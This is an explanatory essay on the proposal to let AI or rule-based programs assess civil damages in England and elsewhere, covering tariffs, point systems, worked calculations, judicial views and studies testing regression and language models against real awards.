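# Automated assessment of civil damages and the right of appeal to a human judge

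## How civil damages are decided, and the proposal to let a machine do it

Damages are the money one person or company must pay another for a civil wrong such as careless driving, a botched operation or a breach of contract. When the two sides cannot agree on the sum, a judge sets it. Automated assessment would give that task to a computer program. Its most prominent advocate in England is Sir Geoffrey Vos, who proposed it as Master of the Rolls, the head of civil justice in England and Wales. Vos suggested that a machine could value an injury in minutes, while a court may take two years, and that a right of appeal to a human judge would make this more attractive. His suggestion covers one step in a longer process.

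### From the collision to the payment

Suppose a van pulls out of a side road and hits a motorcyclist, who breaks a leg and misses five months of work. He collects medical reports, payslips and receipts and claims a sum from the driver's insurer. If the insurer refuses or offers too little, he sues, and a judge has to decide whether the driver is liable, whether the collision caused the losses, and how much money is owed (quantum).

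Liability is the question of whether the defendant is legally responsible for the harm. The judge hears witnesses, perhaps watches dashcam footage, and decides whether the van driver took reasonable care. If he did not, but the motorcyclist was speeding and bears a fifth of the blame, an English court cuts the damages by a fifth.

Causation concerns which losses the wrong caused. The motorcyclist had already booked a knee operation that would have kept him off work for one of the five months. The collision did not cause him to lose that month's pay, so the driver does not owe it. Causation overlaps with liability, since a careless driver who harms nobody owes nothing, but the judge must also decide it separately for each loss claimed.

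Quantum is the amount the defendant owes once the claimant has established liability. The court aims for full compensation, which means putting the claimant, so far as money can, where he would have been without the accident, and no better off. Pecuniary loss, meaning loss with a market price, is easier to assess. Four months' take-home pay at £2,000 a month comes to £8,000, physiotherapy costs £1,200 and repairs to the motorcycle cost £2,800.

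Non-pecuniary loss has no market price. It covers the pain of the fracture, the weeks on crutches, the football he no longer plays. Judges value it by comparison. They look at what earlier courts awarded for similar injuries, allow for inflation and for differences in age, recovery and lasting symptoms, and choose a figure that keeps the new award in line with the old ones. In England and Wales they also consult published guidelines that sort injuries into brackets by type and severity. For minor whiplash from road accidents the state has gone further and imposed a tariff, a binding table of sums. Suppose that comparable broken legs point to £18,000. The whole award is then:

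(£8,000 + £1,200 + £2,800 + £18,000) × 0.8 = £24,000

Most of this is arithmetic. The judgement goes into the inputs: the fifth, the one month and above all the £18,000.

Most claimants never see a judge, because both sides can predict roughly what a judge would do. If both expect an award of £24,000 and a trial would cost each side £3,000 that it could not recover, the motorcyclist would keep £21,000 after a trial and the insurer would pay £27,000, so any settlement between those figures is better for both. But if the insurer thinks it has a one-in-four chance of defeating the claim altogether, its expected cost of going to trial falls to 0.75 × £24,000 + £3,000, or £21,000. No settlement would then benefit both sides, even though they agree exactly on what the injury is worth. A machine that assessed damages would therefore change the settlements in many claims it never assessed, because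 negotiators would bargain around its figure, but it would not help parties who disagree about who caused the crash.

### Rules, models and the place of the human

Rule-based assessment computes damages by explicit, published rules, so the same inputs always give the same sum. A program of this kind would multiply the motorcyclist's monthly pay by the months he lost, look up the fracture in a table, add the receipts and take off a fifth. Anyone who disputes the result can redo the calculation and find the line that is wrong. But someone has to classify the fracture before the program can look it up, and the program awards nothing for a hardship that the table's drafters did not foresee.

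Learned assessment estimates damages with a statistical or language model built from past awards or legal texts. The builders fit the model to earlier decisions instead of setting a value for each injury themselves, and it returns a figure in keeping with those decisions. It can respond to details that no written rule covers, but a claimant cannot retrace its arithmetic line by line, and it reproduces the habits, good or bad, of the old awards. A fixed statistical formula always gives the same answer to the same facts, but a language model may not. Sir Colin Birss, the judiciary's lead judge for AI, said in a speech of April 2026 that such systems "will not answer the same question in the same way every time" (quoted in Tumbridge and Peake, 2026, *Digital Explainer*).

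A human can enter either kind of process before or after the award takes effect. Under human sign-off, a person approves every machine-made draft before it takes effect. The American Arbitration Association, a private body that runs arbitrations, does this in two-party construction disputes decided on documents alone. According to Brodies' *Could AI Adjudicators Become A Reality?* (2026), the AI summarises each side's case, the parties correct the summaries, the AI drafts a decision, and a human arbitrator reviews and corrects the draft before issuing it. An appeal comes afterwards, and only if someone asks for one. If the parties challenge fifty awards in every thousand, judges read fifty files instead of the thousand that sign-off would require. An appeal can be a rehearing, in which a human decides the case afresh, or a review for error, in which a human changes the decision only if it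 contains a legal or factual mistake.

### The proposal as it developed

Vos predicted in an older lecture that the public would trust decisions made by AI if people understood what the machine was deciding and could ultimately question the decision before a human judge (Legal Futures, *Vos*). He added that parties to small claims often want a quick, free resolution and do not much mind whether it is robust. He also expected AI in due course to take "very minor decisions", such as extending a deadline by a few days (Legal Futures, *Let AI help manage cases says president of Supreme Court*).

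In *Keynote speech by the Master of the Rolls*, given at a conference at Durham University on 15 May 2025, Vos (2025) said he had long thought that injured people might prefer to have an AI set their damages "on well-established mechanical principles" rather than wait two years for a human judge to reach a similar, perhaps identical, result. He said that a right of appeal to a human judge would make the offer "even more attractive". He assumed that machine decisions would in time become at least as reliable as human ones in many areas, and admitted that many lawyers reject that premise.

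In the same speech, Vos argued that judicial decisions differ from those of governments and companies because they are final. A citizen can challenge a pension decision in court, but cannot take the court's decision anywhere else. He then noted that a right of appeal to a human judge removes much of this difference. The machine's award becomes another decision that a court can correct, and many people will ask why machines should not decide routine cases. How much reassurance an appeal offers depends on the kind of appeal. Vos observed in passing that appeal courts do not overturn a decision merely because they would have taken a different view of the facts. Under that limit, a motorcyclist who thinks £18,000 is too little for his leg would have to find a mistake in the award.

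By October 2025 his description of the task had changed. Vos (2025), in *What a difference a year makes*, told the Legal Geek conference in London that nobody could really tell him why AI should not assess personal injury damages from "the numerous authorities found in the textbooks". He said it would take a couple of minutes, compared with a wait of perhaps two years. "Mechanical principles" suggests a rule-based program, but a system that derives a figure from textbook cases is a learned one, and is not necessarily as predictable.

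In April 2026, Vos (2026) told law teachers in Exeter, in a talk titled *Lawyers and Legal Education in the Machine Age*, that assessing injury damages is "very much a mechanical or algorithmic exercise" once the machine has access to every relevant recent court authority. Two weeks later he repeated the point to Scottish judges in Edinburgh, in *Artificial Intelligence and the Judiciary* (Vos, 2026), and credited it to Le Club des Juristes, a French group whose report had strengthened his view. The recommendation he quoted from the report is only that courts consider algorithmic systems in compensation cases. Consent was also central to the Edinburgh lecture. Machines would at first decide routine cases only where the parties agreed, though Vos expected agreement to become automatic once people saw how much time and money it saved. That expectation is more plausible for claimants than for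 defendants, because an insurer could refuse if it thought the machine would award more than a judge.

In *AI in Arbitration*, delivered in London on 4 June 2026, Vos (2026) spoke of an injured person having damages assessed "in minutes by a capable AI", then said that courts could not abandon human judges without legislation. He also asked whether every case should keep a final appeal to a human judge. In Durham a year earlier, he had presented that appeal as part of the proposal's attraction, but in London he listed it among the things on which people would disagree.

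His fullest statement since then is the *John Lehane Memorial Lecture* (Vos, 2026), given in Sydney on 18 August 2026. In it he named damages for personal injury and medical negligence as a likely starting point for machine-made decisions, along with the valuation of shares in shareholder disputes. He cited eBay as evidence that people already accept such decisions. By his account, eBay settles 60 million disputes a year, 90% of them without human intervention. The comparison supports his case on speed and scale but less on substance, because a disputed online purchase usually has a price, unlike a personal injury.

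### His reservations, and the reaction

Vos has never presented the idea as ready for use, and some of his doubts concern law and timing. He argued in London that a right to a human judge is so deeply embedded in the British constitution that only legislation could alter it. He also doubts that a machine can be the "independent and impartial tribunal" that European human-rights law requires. Parliament could deal with much of this.

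The doubt about the technology is a bigger problem for his case. Vos acknowledged in June that nobody had yet created the language models needed for particular kinds of dispute, or tested them for reliability and bias, and in August he said this was still true in most countries. The promise of a "similar, perhaps identical" result is therefore a forecast. It may well prove right, because the models are improving quickly, but he cited no trial in which a machine and a judge valued the same injuries.

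Vos also thinks that people will need days or months to accept an unwelcome result, even if a machine reaches it in seconds. He concluded that lawyers would still have a role in explaining the machine's decisions to those who have to live with them. A claimant who receives a disappointing figure two minutes after submitting the papers has had no time to get used to it, and may appeal against an award that he would have accepted after a year of negotiation. Vos has also acknowledged that human sign-off has limits, predicting that judges who are short of time and faced with 1,000 machine recommendations will end up approving them.

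Other senior judges disagree about the idea. Shortly before the London speech, Lord Briggs of the Supreme Court argued in *AI and Civil Justice* (Briggs, 2026) that whether AI should replace judges is a "democratic question" for the people, and especially taxpayers, to decide, not judges. *High Court Judge Says AI Could Be Used In Simple Cases* (Janes, 2026) reported on the day of the speech that Mrs Justice Joanna Smith saw "definitely scope" for AI to decide matters such as parking disputes. The retired Supreme Court justice Lord Sumption opposes letting AI decide cases. In Scottish Legal News' *Lord Sumption warns AI should never replace human judges*, he accepts its use only for managing and summarising large volumes of material.

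Official policy is closer to Sumption's view. On 9 October 2026 the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Position Statement on the Judicial use of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) committed the judges of England and Wales to using AI "to support but not replace judicial decision-making". Legal Cheek's *Judiciary gives AI cautious thumbs-up (but draws line at robot judges)* (2026) quotes a stricter passage, under which AI tools must not determine the outcome of a case and the responsible judge must approve every output used in judicial work. These rules require human sign-off and exclude what Vos described. The statement came from Birss. The King had by then approved him as the next Master of the Rolls, according to Legal Cheek's *Sir Colin Birss named next Master of the Rolls* (2026). Vos was due to retire on 31 October, according to Canadian Lawyer's *Artificial intelligence could become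 the preferred judge of minor disputes*.

The idea has outlasted his term of office. In November 2026 Lord Sales, deputy president of the Supreme Court, suggested that AI might act as "a specialist first-instance decision-maker subject to review by a human court" (quoted in Hilborne, 2026, *Sales*). He thought first of regulatory, planning and welfare decisions, and named low-value civil disputes as another possible area for experiment. He also warned that judges who stop researching, analysing and writing for themselves will lose the ability to check a machine's decisions, which is a problem for any scheme that relies on human correction. If he is right, appeals against a machine's valuation of an injury will become less useful the longer judges go without valuing injuries themselves.

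### Three claims to test

The proposal rests on three claims that can be tested against evidence. The first is that a machine would be at least as consistent as judges. It would produce no more noise (unwanted variation between decisions on the same facts) than they do, and it would introduce no new bias (error that pushes awards in the same direction on average). The second is that a machine would be faster. This depends on how much of the two-year wait is spent valuing the injury rather than on the steps that have to come first. The third is that an appeal to a human judge would make the machine's awards acceptable to the people who receive and pay them, and would leave somebody accountable for mistakes.

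## How a rule-based assessment turns an injury into a sum

A program that follows published rules has to start from facts that somebody has already established about the injury, such as a diagnosis, a recovery time or a percentage of disability. England, Italy, Spain and Ireland all have written rules for turning such facts into a sum. The rules differ, but an assessment under any of them goes through the same seven steps.

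| Step | What a program can do | What a person has to decide |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Establish the facts | Collect the medical report, payslips and receipts | What the accident did to the claimant, and which evidence to believe |
| 2. Classify the injury | Check it against a legal definition | Borderline cases, such as whether someone's anxiety is "minor" |
| 3. Grade its severity or duration | Place a known figure in the right band | The figure itself, which is often a forecast |
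| 4. Find the sum | Look it up or calculate it | Where the injury belongs, if the rule gives a range |
| 5. Apply uplifts and caps | Enforce the maximum | Whether the case deserves an uplift, and how much |
| 6. Combine several injuries | Add the sums and enforce any minimum | How far the injuries overlap |
| 7. Add pecuniary loss | Total the bills and lost pay, and multiply out future losses | Which losses the accident caused, and how long they will last |

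The countries differ most at step 4. An English whiplash claimant can look up the sum in a table based on how long the injury lasts. An Italian court calculates it from points of disability, and an Irish judge chooses a figure within a published range.

### A table of durations

Whiplash is a strain to the soft tissue of the neck, back or shoulder, typically after a car is hit from behind. The Civil Liability Act 2018 lets the Lord Chancellor, the justice minister, set the non-pecuniary damages for it. The Act covers drivers and passengers who recover within two years, but not motorcyclists. If the man with the broken leg had also strained his neck, a judge would have valued the strain in the ordinary way.

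The sum depends on how long the injury lasts. Official Injury Claim's *Guide to Making a Claim* (2025), written for users of the online service where most of these claims begin, lists the amounts for accidents on or after 31 May 2025:

| Duration of the whiplash injury | Whiplash only | With minor psychological injury |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 3 months | £275 | £300 |
| Over 3, up to 6 months | £565 | £595 |
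| Over 6, up to 9 months | £965 | £1,025 |
| Over 9, up to 12 months | £1,510 | £1,595 |
| Over 12, up to 15 months | £2,335 | £2,435 |
| Over 15, up to 18 months | £3,445 | £3,550 |
| Over 18, up to 24 months | £4,830 | £4,975 |

Under *The Whiplash Injury (Amendment) Regulations 2025* (2025), an older table with lower sums still applies to earlier accidents, so a program has to hold both tables and check the date of the accident first.

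Suppose a passenger's neck hurts for seven months and her back for two. The tariff sets one sum for all her whiplash injuries together, and the band depends on her neck, which took longer to heal. She receives £965, or £1,025 if the accident also made her nervous in cars, however long the nervousness lasted.

A program can do all of this almost instantly once it has the figure of seven months. That figure comes from a doctor, who may examine the claimant before she has recovered and so have to forecast it. If the doctor expects recovery in eight to ten months, the injury could fall into either of two bands, with awards that differ by £545. The Ministry of Justice's *Statutory Review of the Whiplash Injury Regulations 2021* (2024) records that claimants argue for the higher band in these cases and insurers for the lower. The Lord Chancellor blamed unclear medical reports and did not change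 the bands.

Yoann Rabot, whose claim later reached the Supreme Court, had this forecast, along with some travel anxiety. The district judge put him in the higher band and awarded £1,390 from the table then in force. A program that used the midpoint of the forecast, nine months, would have put him in the lower band and awarded £895. Either convention would treat all claimants alike, but someone has to choose between them, and in this case the choice changes the award by more than a third.

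A court can add up to 20% to the award in exceptional cases. The claimant must show that the whiplash was exceptionally severe or that exceptional circumstances made the suffering worse. A professional violinist with a strained neck might try the second argument. Neither the Act nor the regulations define "exceptional", and in 2024 the Lord Chancellor refused to define it, saying that all cases are different. The court therefore has to use its judgement, but the cap limits the increase to £193 on an award of £965. The cap followed a debate in Parliament and matches the one in a similar Italian rule.

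### Points of disability

Italian doctors express a permanent injury as a percentage of disability, and each percentage point is worth money. The national table in the Gazzetta Ufficiale's *Decreto del Presidente della Repubblica 13 gennaio 2025, n. 12* (2025) covers injuries of 10 to 100 points from medical treatment and from road and boating accidents. It applies to accidents that happened after it came into force on 5 March 2025. From the description in the Governo italiano's *Relazione illustrativa* (2024), the explanatory report on a draft of the decree, the calculation comes to this:

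award = base point × points × disability multiplier × age factor × (1 + increase for suffering) × (1 + personal increase)

The base point is the value of a single point for a newborn child. It was €939.78 from April 2023, and the government revises it periodically. The disability multiplier rises with the number of points, so a 40-point injury pays more than twice as much as a 20-point one. The age factor falls with the claimant's age, because an older person will live with the disability for fewer years. The ministry derived this factor from national mortality tables and the legal rate of interest.

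The last two terms allow some adjustment for the individual claimant. The increase for suffering covers mental distress, and the decree gives a minimum, middle and maximum value for each combination of points and age. A judge may also add a personal increase of up to 30% if the claimant proves that the injury has seriously affected particular activities or relationships. Temporary disability is a separate item, and the decree adds between 30% and 60% to it for suffering.

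An older scale for injuries of one to nine points works in the same way and is simple enough to calculate by hand. Its age factor takes off 0.5% for each year from the eleventh, according to Ability Channel's *Art. 139 (Danno biologico per lesioni di lieve entità)* (2014). The multipliers for eight and nine points are 2.1 and 2.3, as the lawyer Marco Bona set out in slides for the Turin bar (Bona (2025)). With the 2023 base point, and before any increases, a 40-year-old with nine points of disability receives:

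€939.78 × 9 × 2.3 × 0.85 = €16,535

With eight points he would receive €13,420. The ninth point adds €3,115, nearly four times the €799 paid for the first. If two doctors disagree by one point, the award can change by almost a quarter, and even a very precise formula can't determine which doctor is right.

The problem is bigger for serious injuries because, when the Italian government drafted the 2025 table, there was no official list of how many points each serious impairment was worth. The government left that list to a separate health ministry decree and accepted that, until then, courts would keep setting the percentage in each case from experts' reports. The parties can disagree widely about that percentage. In a road-accident claim that a Milan judge referred to Italy's highest civil court, the claimant put his permanent disability at 35% and the insurer put it at 25% (Corte di Cassazione,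 2026).

Spain has gone further than Italy in writing its rules down. Its statutory scale for road accidents, rewritten in 2015, also converts points and age into money, but it extends to lost earnings, for which it supplies tables. It has a formula for combining permanent injuries as well. If the worst injury scores M points and the next scores m, the combined score is:

M + (100 − M) × m / 100

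Injuries of 30 and 10 points combine to 37, not 40, because the second is counted as 10% of the 70 points of health left after the first. This keeps the total from ever passing 100. The formula does not account for interactions between injuries, so the law adds 10% to the combined score when injuries affecting the same functions significantly aggravate one another. The increase is fixed, but someone must decide whether injuries such as a bad knee and a bad hip qualify for it.

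### A range for the judge to choose from

England has no tariff for most injuries, only the brackets in the Judicial College Guidelines, which summarise past awards. A working party of judges and barristers prepares the guidelines. The current edition dates from April 2026, according to TG Chambers' *Publication of the 18th edition of the Judicial College Guidelines* (2026). The brackets do not bind a court. Folan, Allchorne and Fuller (2026), in *18th edition of Judicial College Guidelines published*, quote a warning from the introduction to the previous edition that "no two injuries are the same in their effect".

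A program can cope with some brackets quite well. A minor injury that heals completely within seven days is worth up to £910, and one that heals within 28 days is worth £910 to £1,810. Official Injury Claim tells claimants who recovered in ten days to use the longer bracket and aim for its lower end. One could turn that advice into a formula by moving along the bracket in proportion to the extra days:

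£910 + (10 − 7) / (28 − 7) × (£1,810 − £910) = £1,039

But the number of days is only one factor. For a neck injury outside the tariff, the guidelines also list the intensity of the pain, the effect on work and social life, the treatment and the need for medication, without assigning them weights. A programmer would have to invent the weights, and for serious injuries that choice could change the award substantially. The bracket for very severe brain damage runs from £372,570 to £533,720, according to the law firm MFMac (2026).

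Ireland uses the same design but binds its judges more tightly. Its Judicial Council, whose members are the country's judges, adopted the Personal Injuries Guidelines in 2021. An Irish judge must have regard to the brackets and give reasons for departing from them. Where a claimant has several injuries, the judge uses the bracket for the most serious one to value it, then adds an uplift for the rest. The guidelines don't set the size of the uplift. An Irish program could therefore look up the bracket and flag any award outside it, but it would need a person or a statistical model to choose the amount.

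### Two injuries at once

Tariffs are harder to apply when they cover only part of an injury. Most whiplash claims involve a mixed injury of this kind. In the last three months of 2023, 43,159 of the 62,557 whiplash claims on the official portal included some other injury. The UK Supreme Court gave these figures in *Hassam and another v Rabot and another* (2024), the judgment that settled how courts should value such claims.

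The difficulty is that two injuries can cause the same suffering. A man with a strained neck and a strained knee may miss his weekly tennis because of either. If the tariff pays him for the tennis and the ordinary award pays him for it again, he receives too much. Courts already had a method for several ordinary injuries, from the 2011 case of *Sadler v Filipiak*. The judge values each injury separately, adds the figures, then stands back and adjusts the total if it does not fit the combined effect. The Supreme Court adapted this to the tariff. Write T for the tariff sum, C for the ordinary award for the other injury and D for the deduction for overlap. Then:

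award = T + C − D, but never less than C

The deduction comes out of C, because only the Lord Chancellor can change the tariff sum, T. The minimum ensures that nobody receives less for two injuries than for one of them alone, so the deduction can never be larger than T.

Suppose a car passenger suffers ten months of neck pain and some travel anxiety after an accident in June 2026. She also strains a knee, which recovers in six to seven months and barely affects her daily life. The tariff sets £1,595 for the neck pain and anxiety, and the 18th edition of the guidelines values a knee strain like hers at about £2,980. The total is about £4,575, and the award cannot be less than the amount for the knee.

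There is no formula for the overlap. The two cases before the Supreme Court give some idea of the range. Rabot had strained both knees as well as his neck and back, and the district judge took £790, or 32%, off the £2,500 for his knees. In the companion case, the taxi driver Matthew Briggs had other injuries valued at £3,000, and the Court of Appeal took off £340, or 11%. The rule would allow the passenger's judge to deduct either percentage from her knee award, leaving her with £3,621 at 32% or £4,247 at 11%. If she also lost £450 in pay and spent £400 on physiotherapy, the total would be £4,471 or £5,097.

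Briggs's case also shows how the minimum applies. The district judge originally deducted £1,040, which brought Briggs's total down to £2,800, less than the £3,000 his other injuries were worth alone. A program would have detected this immediately, but it would only have raised the total to £3,000. The Court of Appeal used its judgement to add a further £500, awarding him £3,500.

Sir Geoffrey Vos, who would later propose that machines assess damages, dissented in the Court of Appeal. He thought the majority's method was not "adequately scientific". Under his rule, the court would award the tariff sum and add the ordinary rate only for suffering that the other injury alone had caused. If the passenger's knee had caused no separate suffering, she would receive £1,595, but she would receive £2,980 if she claimed for the knee alone and did not mention her neck. Lord Burrows, who gave the Supreme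 Court's judgment, imagined a trial in which the insurer insists that the claimant has whiplash and the claimant denies it.

Lord Burrows also objected that the exact rule needed exact facts. Doctors do not normally report which hours of discomfort came from the neck and which from the knee, and counsel for the defendants accepted that doctors would have to start writing more precise reports. Vos gave no figures for the two cases and would have sent them back to the district judge. His rule appears more mechanical, but it would shift the difficult judgement from the judge to the doctor. The Supreme Court preferred a deduction that it called rough and ready.

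Parliament could remove the discretion by fixing the deduction at, say, a fifth of the ordinary award. The passenger would then receive £3,979 from any court or computer that assessed the claim. So would a claimant whose two injuries did not overlap, even though the deduction is meant to correct for overlap.

### Losses that continue into the future

Past pecuniary loss is a matter of adding up receipts. Future loss needs one more formula, because the court usually pays it as a lump sum today, and the claimant can invest the money. The award is the annual loss times a multiplier:

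multiplier = p₁/(1 + r) + p₂/(1 + r)² + … + pₙ/(1 + r)ⁿ

Here r is the discount rate, which is the return above inflation that the law assumes the claimant will earn, and n is the number of years the loss could last. Each p is the probability that the claimant will still be alive in the corresponding year. Actuaries publish tables of multipliers, so nobody has to calculate the series by hand.

Suppose the motorcyclist's leg never heals properly and he has to take a job that pays £10,000 a year less, with 20 years to go until retirement. To keep the sum simple, assume he is certain to live that long and receives each year's pay at the end of the year. The discount rate in England and Wales has been 0.5% since January 2025, which gives a multiplier of 18.99 and an award of about £189,900. At the previous rate of −0.25%, the multiplier would have been 20.53 and the award about £205,300. The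 Lord Chancellor sets this rate too, so the whole difference comes from a minister's decision.

A factual finding can matter far more. If the judge decides that he will retrain and recover his old income after five years, the multiplier falls to 4.93 and the award to about £49,300. Future loss is the most mathematical part of the award, but to choose between 5 years and 20, someone has to judge how determined he is, how good his prospects are and what employers in his town want, none of which actuarial tables cover.

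### Who sets the numbers, and how they lose value

Every rule-based assessment contains figures that somebody chose. The Lord Chancellor sets those for whiplash, but must consult the Lady Chief Justice and obtain the approval of both Houses of Parliament. In Italy, government ministries drew up the national table with technical help from the insurance regulator. They first required the new awards for a child in its first year, added together for every grade from 10 to 100 points, to equal the total under the 2018 edition of the Milan table, which judges already used. That total was about €35 million. According to the Tribunale di Milano, the Milan table summarises the results of monitoring court judgments. The national total was therefore based on what judges had been awarding, and the ministries decided how to distribute it across the grades.

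Once the figures are in force, inflation reduces their real value. The Lord Chancellor must review the whiplash tariff at least every three years. In the lowest band, for example, the sum of £240 before the 2024 review included £20 for the inflation that the government had expected between 2021 and 2024. Officials removed the £20, raised the remaining £220 to £260 to account for actual inflation, and added £15 for the inflation they expected by 2027, which brought the sum to £275. Increases across the tariff were 14 to 15%.

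Hansard (2025), the official record of parliamentary debates, records that 29 of the 32 respondents to the government's call for evidence opposed the forecast element. Insurers thought it inflated awards. Claimants' representatives wanted annual increases or an automatic link to prices, which would protect claimants if the forecast proved too low, as it had the first time. Spain already raises its sums every year in line with an index.

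The Lord Chancellor rejected annual increases because she feared that claimants would delay settling to get the next one. That reason looks weak because the tariff sum depends on the date of the accident, so a claimant who waits gains nothing unless the increases also apply to old accidents. For example, somebody injured on 30 May 2025 will receive the 2021 sum however long the claim takes.

The guidelines for other injuries, which follow the Retail Prices Index, have risen much faster than the tariff, which follows the Consumer Prices Index. The 2024 edition raised its brackets by about 22% and the 2026 edition by a further 8.26%. The top figure for a neck injury outside the tariff that heals within three months is now £3,240, up from £2,450 in 2021. The equivalent tariff sum has fallen from just under 10% of that figure to 8.5%. Some of the gap comes from the choice of index, since the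 Office for National Statistics considers that the Retail Prices Index tends to overstate inflation. But judges, unlike a program bound by the tariff, can also update awards between editions. St John's Chambers notes that claimants can ask the court to add any inflation since August 2025, the date to which the current brackets are adjusted.

### A tariff as a cut in compensation

Before the tariff, the average award for nine months of whiplash was about £2,600. In 2021 the tariff paid £840. Awards for the shortest injuries fell by around 90%. These cuts are the basis of the most serious objection to tariffs, that a government can use one to reduce compensation while appearing only to simplify it.

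Lord Marks, a Liberal Democrat peer, told the House of Lords in May 2025 that many claimants might feel "short-changed" because no judge had considered their particular suffering. He would have preferred district judges to decide using the guidelines. In the same debate Lord Sandhurst, a Conservative who supported the increase, said the Motor Accident Solicitors Society had complained that the original sums were far below those for comparable injuries outside road accidents. Pump Court Chambers' *Latest whiplash regulations effective from 31 May 2025* reports that claimants' representatives widely agree that even the new sums are much too low. These lawyers have an interest in higher awards, but the government does not dispute the size of the reduction.

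The government defends the reduction on policy grounds. The Act was meant to discourage false and exaggerated claims and lower the cost of motor insurance, and ministers call the tariff "proportionate" compensation. Lord Ponsonby, the minister replying to Lord Marks, pointed out that judges keep some discretion through the 20% uplift. He could not put a figure on the savings, but cited a Treasury report, based on insurers' own information, that policyholders had paid lower premiums between 2020 and 2023 as a result. He added that this was not the government's own finding.

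The uplift does not really answer Lord Marks's objection, because it is small and only exceptional cases qualify. The argument about premiums is better, because every driver pays for whiplash awards and Parliament is entitled to weigh drivers' interests against those of injured passengers. But it does not show that eight months of neck pain is worth £965, and the Supreme Court accepted that the tariff is not meant to provide full compensation. A program that applied the tariff would produce no noise once the duration was known. It would also have a large downward bias compared with what judges used to award, as Parliament intended.

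Statutory tables need not have this effect. The consumer group Assoutenti (2021) objected to an early draft of the Italian table because, by its rough calculation, insurers would save money on injuries up to at least the 90th point. In 2022 the ministries adjusted the multipliers to bring awards closer to those of the courts. Italy's Council of State found that the national table pays more than the Milan table for some grades of disability, but the Milan judge calculated that it pays €21,529.50 less at 35%.

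English judges have resisted any extension of the whiplash model. When the Lord Chancellor consulted them on the new sums, they endorsed the increase but said they would not welcome any further departure from the principle that courts assess damages. Vos delivered this message, as Legal Futures' *Judges tell government not to extend whiplash tariff model* reports. The government had made it public by early April 2025, weeks before he told his Durham audience that injured people might prefer an AI. The two positions are compatible if the AI takes its figures from what courts have awarded rather than from a minister's table. It would then have to derive them from thousands of past cases, most of which no one has ever reduced to a rule.

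## Systems that learn the figure from past awards

To build a system that learns from past awards, developers collect judgments and record the factors that might have affected each award, such as the type of injury, the claimant's age, the length of recovery and any share of fault. They fit a model that predicts the award from these factors, then test it on judgments they held back.

Recording the features is laborious because judgments are written in prose. Hyde, Delaborde and colleagues (2025), in *Droit et intelligence artificielle*, studied two French products that give lawyers statistics on past awards. People annotate the decisions for JurisData Analytics, while software does it for LegalMetrics. Software can process far more judgments, but if it records the sum claimed as the sum awarded, the error affects every statistic that uses that case.

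Suppose a builder has fitted a simple regression to past awards for broken legs, and it comes out as:

award = £4,000 + £1,000 × months of recovery + £5,000 if pain persists

A motorcyclist who took nine months to recover and still has pain would receive £18,000. Another program might find the five most similar past cases instead of using the formula. If those claimants received £14,000, £16,500, £18,000, £19,000 and £26,000, it would offer the middle figure, also £18,000, and could report the range of the middle three awards, £16,500 to £19,000. The claimant who got £26,000 may have been a dancer or had a generous judge. The program cannot distinguish these explanations unless somebody recorded her occupation.

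### Lost baggage in Brazil

Brazilian judges have no tariff for the distress of a cancelled flight or a lost suitcase. Dal Pont, Sabo and colleagues (2023), in *Regression applied to legal judgments to predict compensation for immaterial damage*, tried to predict these awards from 928 judgments of a small-claims court in Santa Catarina. A legal expert read every judgment and noted details such as the hours of delay, the days without baggage and any overbooking. The researchers combined her notes with counts of the words and phrases in the text and tried several kinds of regression. Adding the notes and the phrase counts improved the predictions more than any other refinement.

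The awards ranged from 304 to 25,000 reais, with an average of 6,344 and a standard deviation of 3,471. Guessing the average every time would therefore give a root-mean-square error (a measure that penalises large misses heavily) of about 3,471 reais, more than half the average award. A model has to do much better than that to be useful. Dal Pont and colleagues consider the error of their best version acceptable in legal practice, based on their legal expert's experience.

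They wanted to give the parties an estimate early enough to encourage a settlement. But they removed only the result from each judgment before giving it to the model, and left in the judge's reasoning, which nobody has at the start of a lawsuit. A model can look accurate because the text it is given contains most of the answer. Lera, Firouzi and colleagues (2026), in *Limits of Predictability in Civil Litigation*, find the same flaw in many studies of legal prediction.

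The expert also recorded which of 31 judges had decided each case. That makes sense for a forecast, since some judges award more than others. A system that sets awards would have to leave out the judge's identity, because a passenger's compensation should not depend on which judge the program imitates.

### When a language model reads the file

With a language model, nobody has to choose the features in advance. The builder supplies the medical report, the statements and some past judgments, and asks for a figure. The claimant's work as a dancer can affect that figure even if no one made a column for occupation. But there is no list of feature weights to inspect, and the reasons the model prints may not explain the figure.

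The largest test of such models against real awards concerns human rights rather than accidents. When the European Court of Human Rights finds that a state has violated someone's rights, it can award money for suffering and humiliation, but it has no published formula for doing so. Pu, Gonzalez-Salzberg and colleagues collected 14,575 of these decisions for *How Much is a Human Right Worth?* (2026). They fitted their models to the older decisions and tested them on the latest 2,897, from December 2021 to March 2026. Every model received the Court's account of the facts and the rights it had found violated, but not the sum claimed or the Court's reasoning about money.

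| Method | Average error |
|---|---|
| Always guess the median of the earlier awards | €11,006 |
| Boosted trees (many small decision trees added together) | €9,881 |
| Small language model fitted to the earlier awards | €10,074 |
| Median award in the most similar earlier cases | €10,177 |
| Best general language model, prompted to reason in steps | €10,782 |
| GPT-5.4, prompted to reason in steps | €16,266 |
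| GPT-5.4, the same with up to five similar cases and their awards | €22,051 |
| GPT-5.4, asked directly | €25,438 |

The best method did only 10.2% better than guessing the same figure for every case, and GPT-5.4 did worse than that guess in every version. Giving GPT-5.4 similar past cases made its step-by-step answers worse. However, it received at most five such cases, whereas Vos envisages a machine with access to every relevant recent court authority.

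A small number of large awards distort these averages. Only 118 of the test cases ended in more than €50,000, but the boosted trees missed those awards by about €126,000 on average, which accounts for over half of their total error. Their median error across all cases was €2,315. GPT-5.4 was less accurate in typical cases too. When it reasoned in steps, its median error was €5,000, compared with €3,200 for the constant guess.

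In one case with 195 applicants, the Court awarded €7,500 in total, but the language model Qwen3.5-Plus predicted €1.5 million, apparently because it multiplied a plausible sum by the number of applicants. Pu and colleagues found that the models' legal reasoning often looked sensible while the figure was on the wrong scale. They suggest this happens because standard training teaches a language model to predict the next piece of text, so it does not penalise an error of €500,000 a hundred times as heavily as an error of €5,000.

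These results are evidence against using an off-the-shelf chatbot to assess damages, but they do not show that machines are worse than judges. Pu and colleagues did not ask a second panel of judges to value the same cases, so we don't know how close human assessors would have come to the recorded awards. They also point out that several sums may be defensible on the same facts, while their test counts only one as correct. They ran each of the large models only once. Newer models, or models trained specifically to estimate amounts, could do much better.

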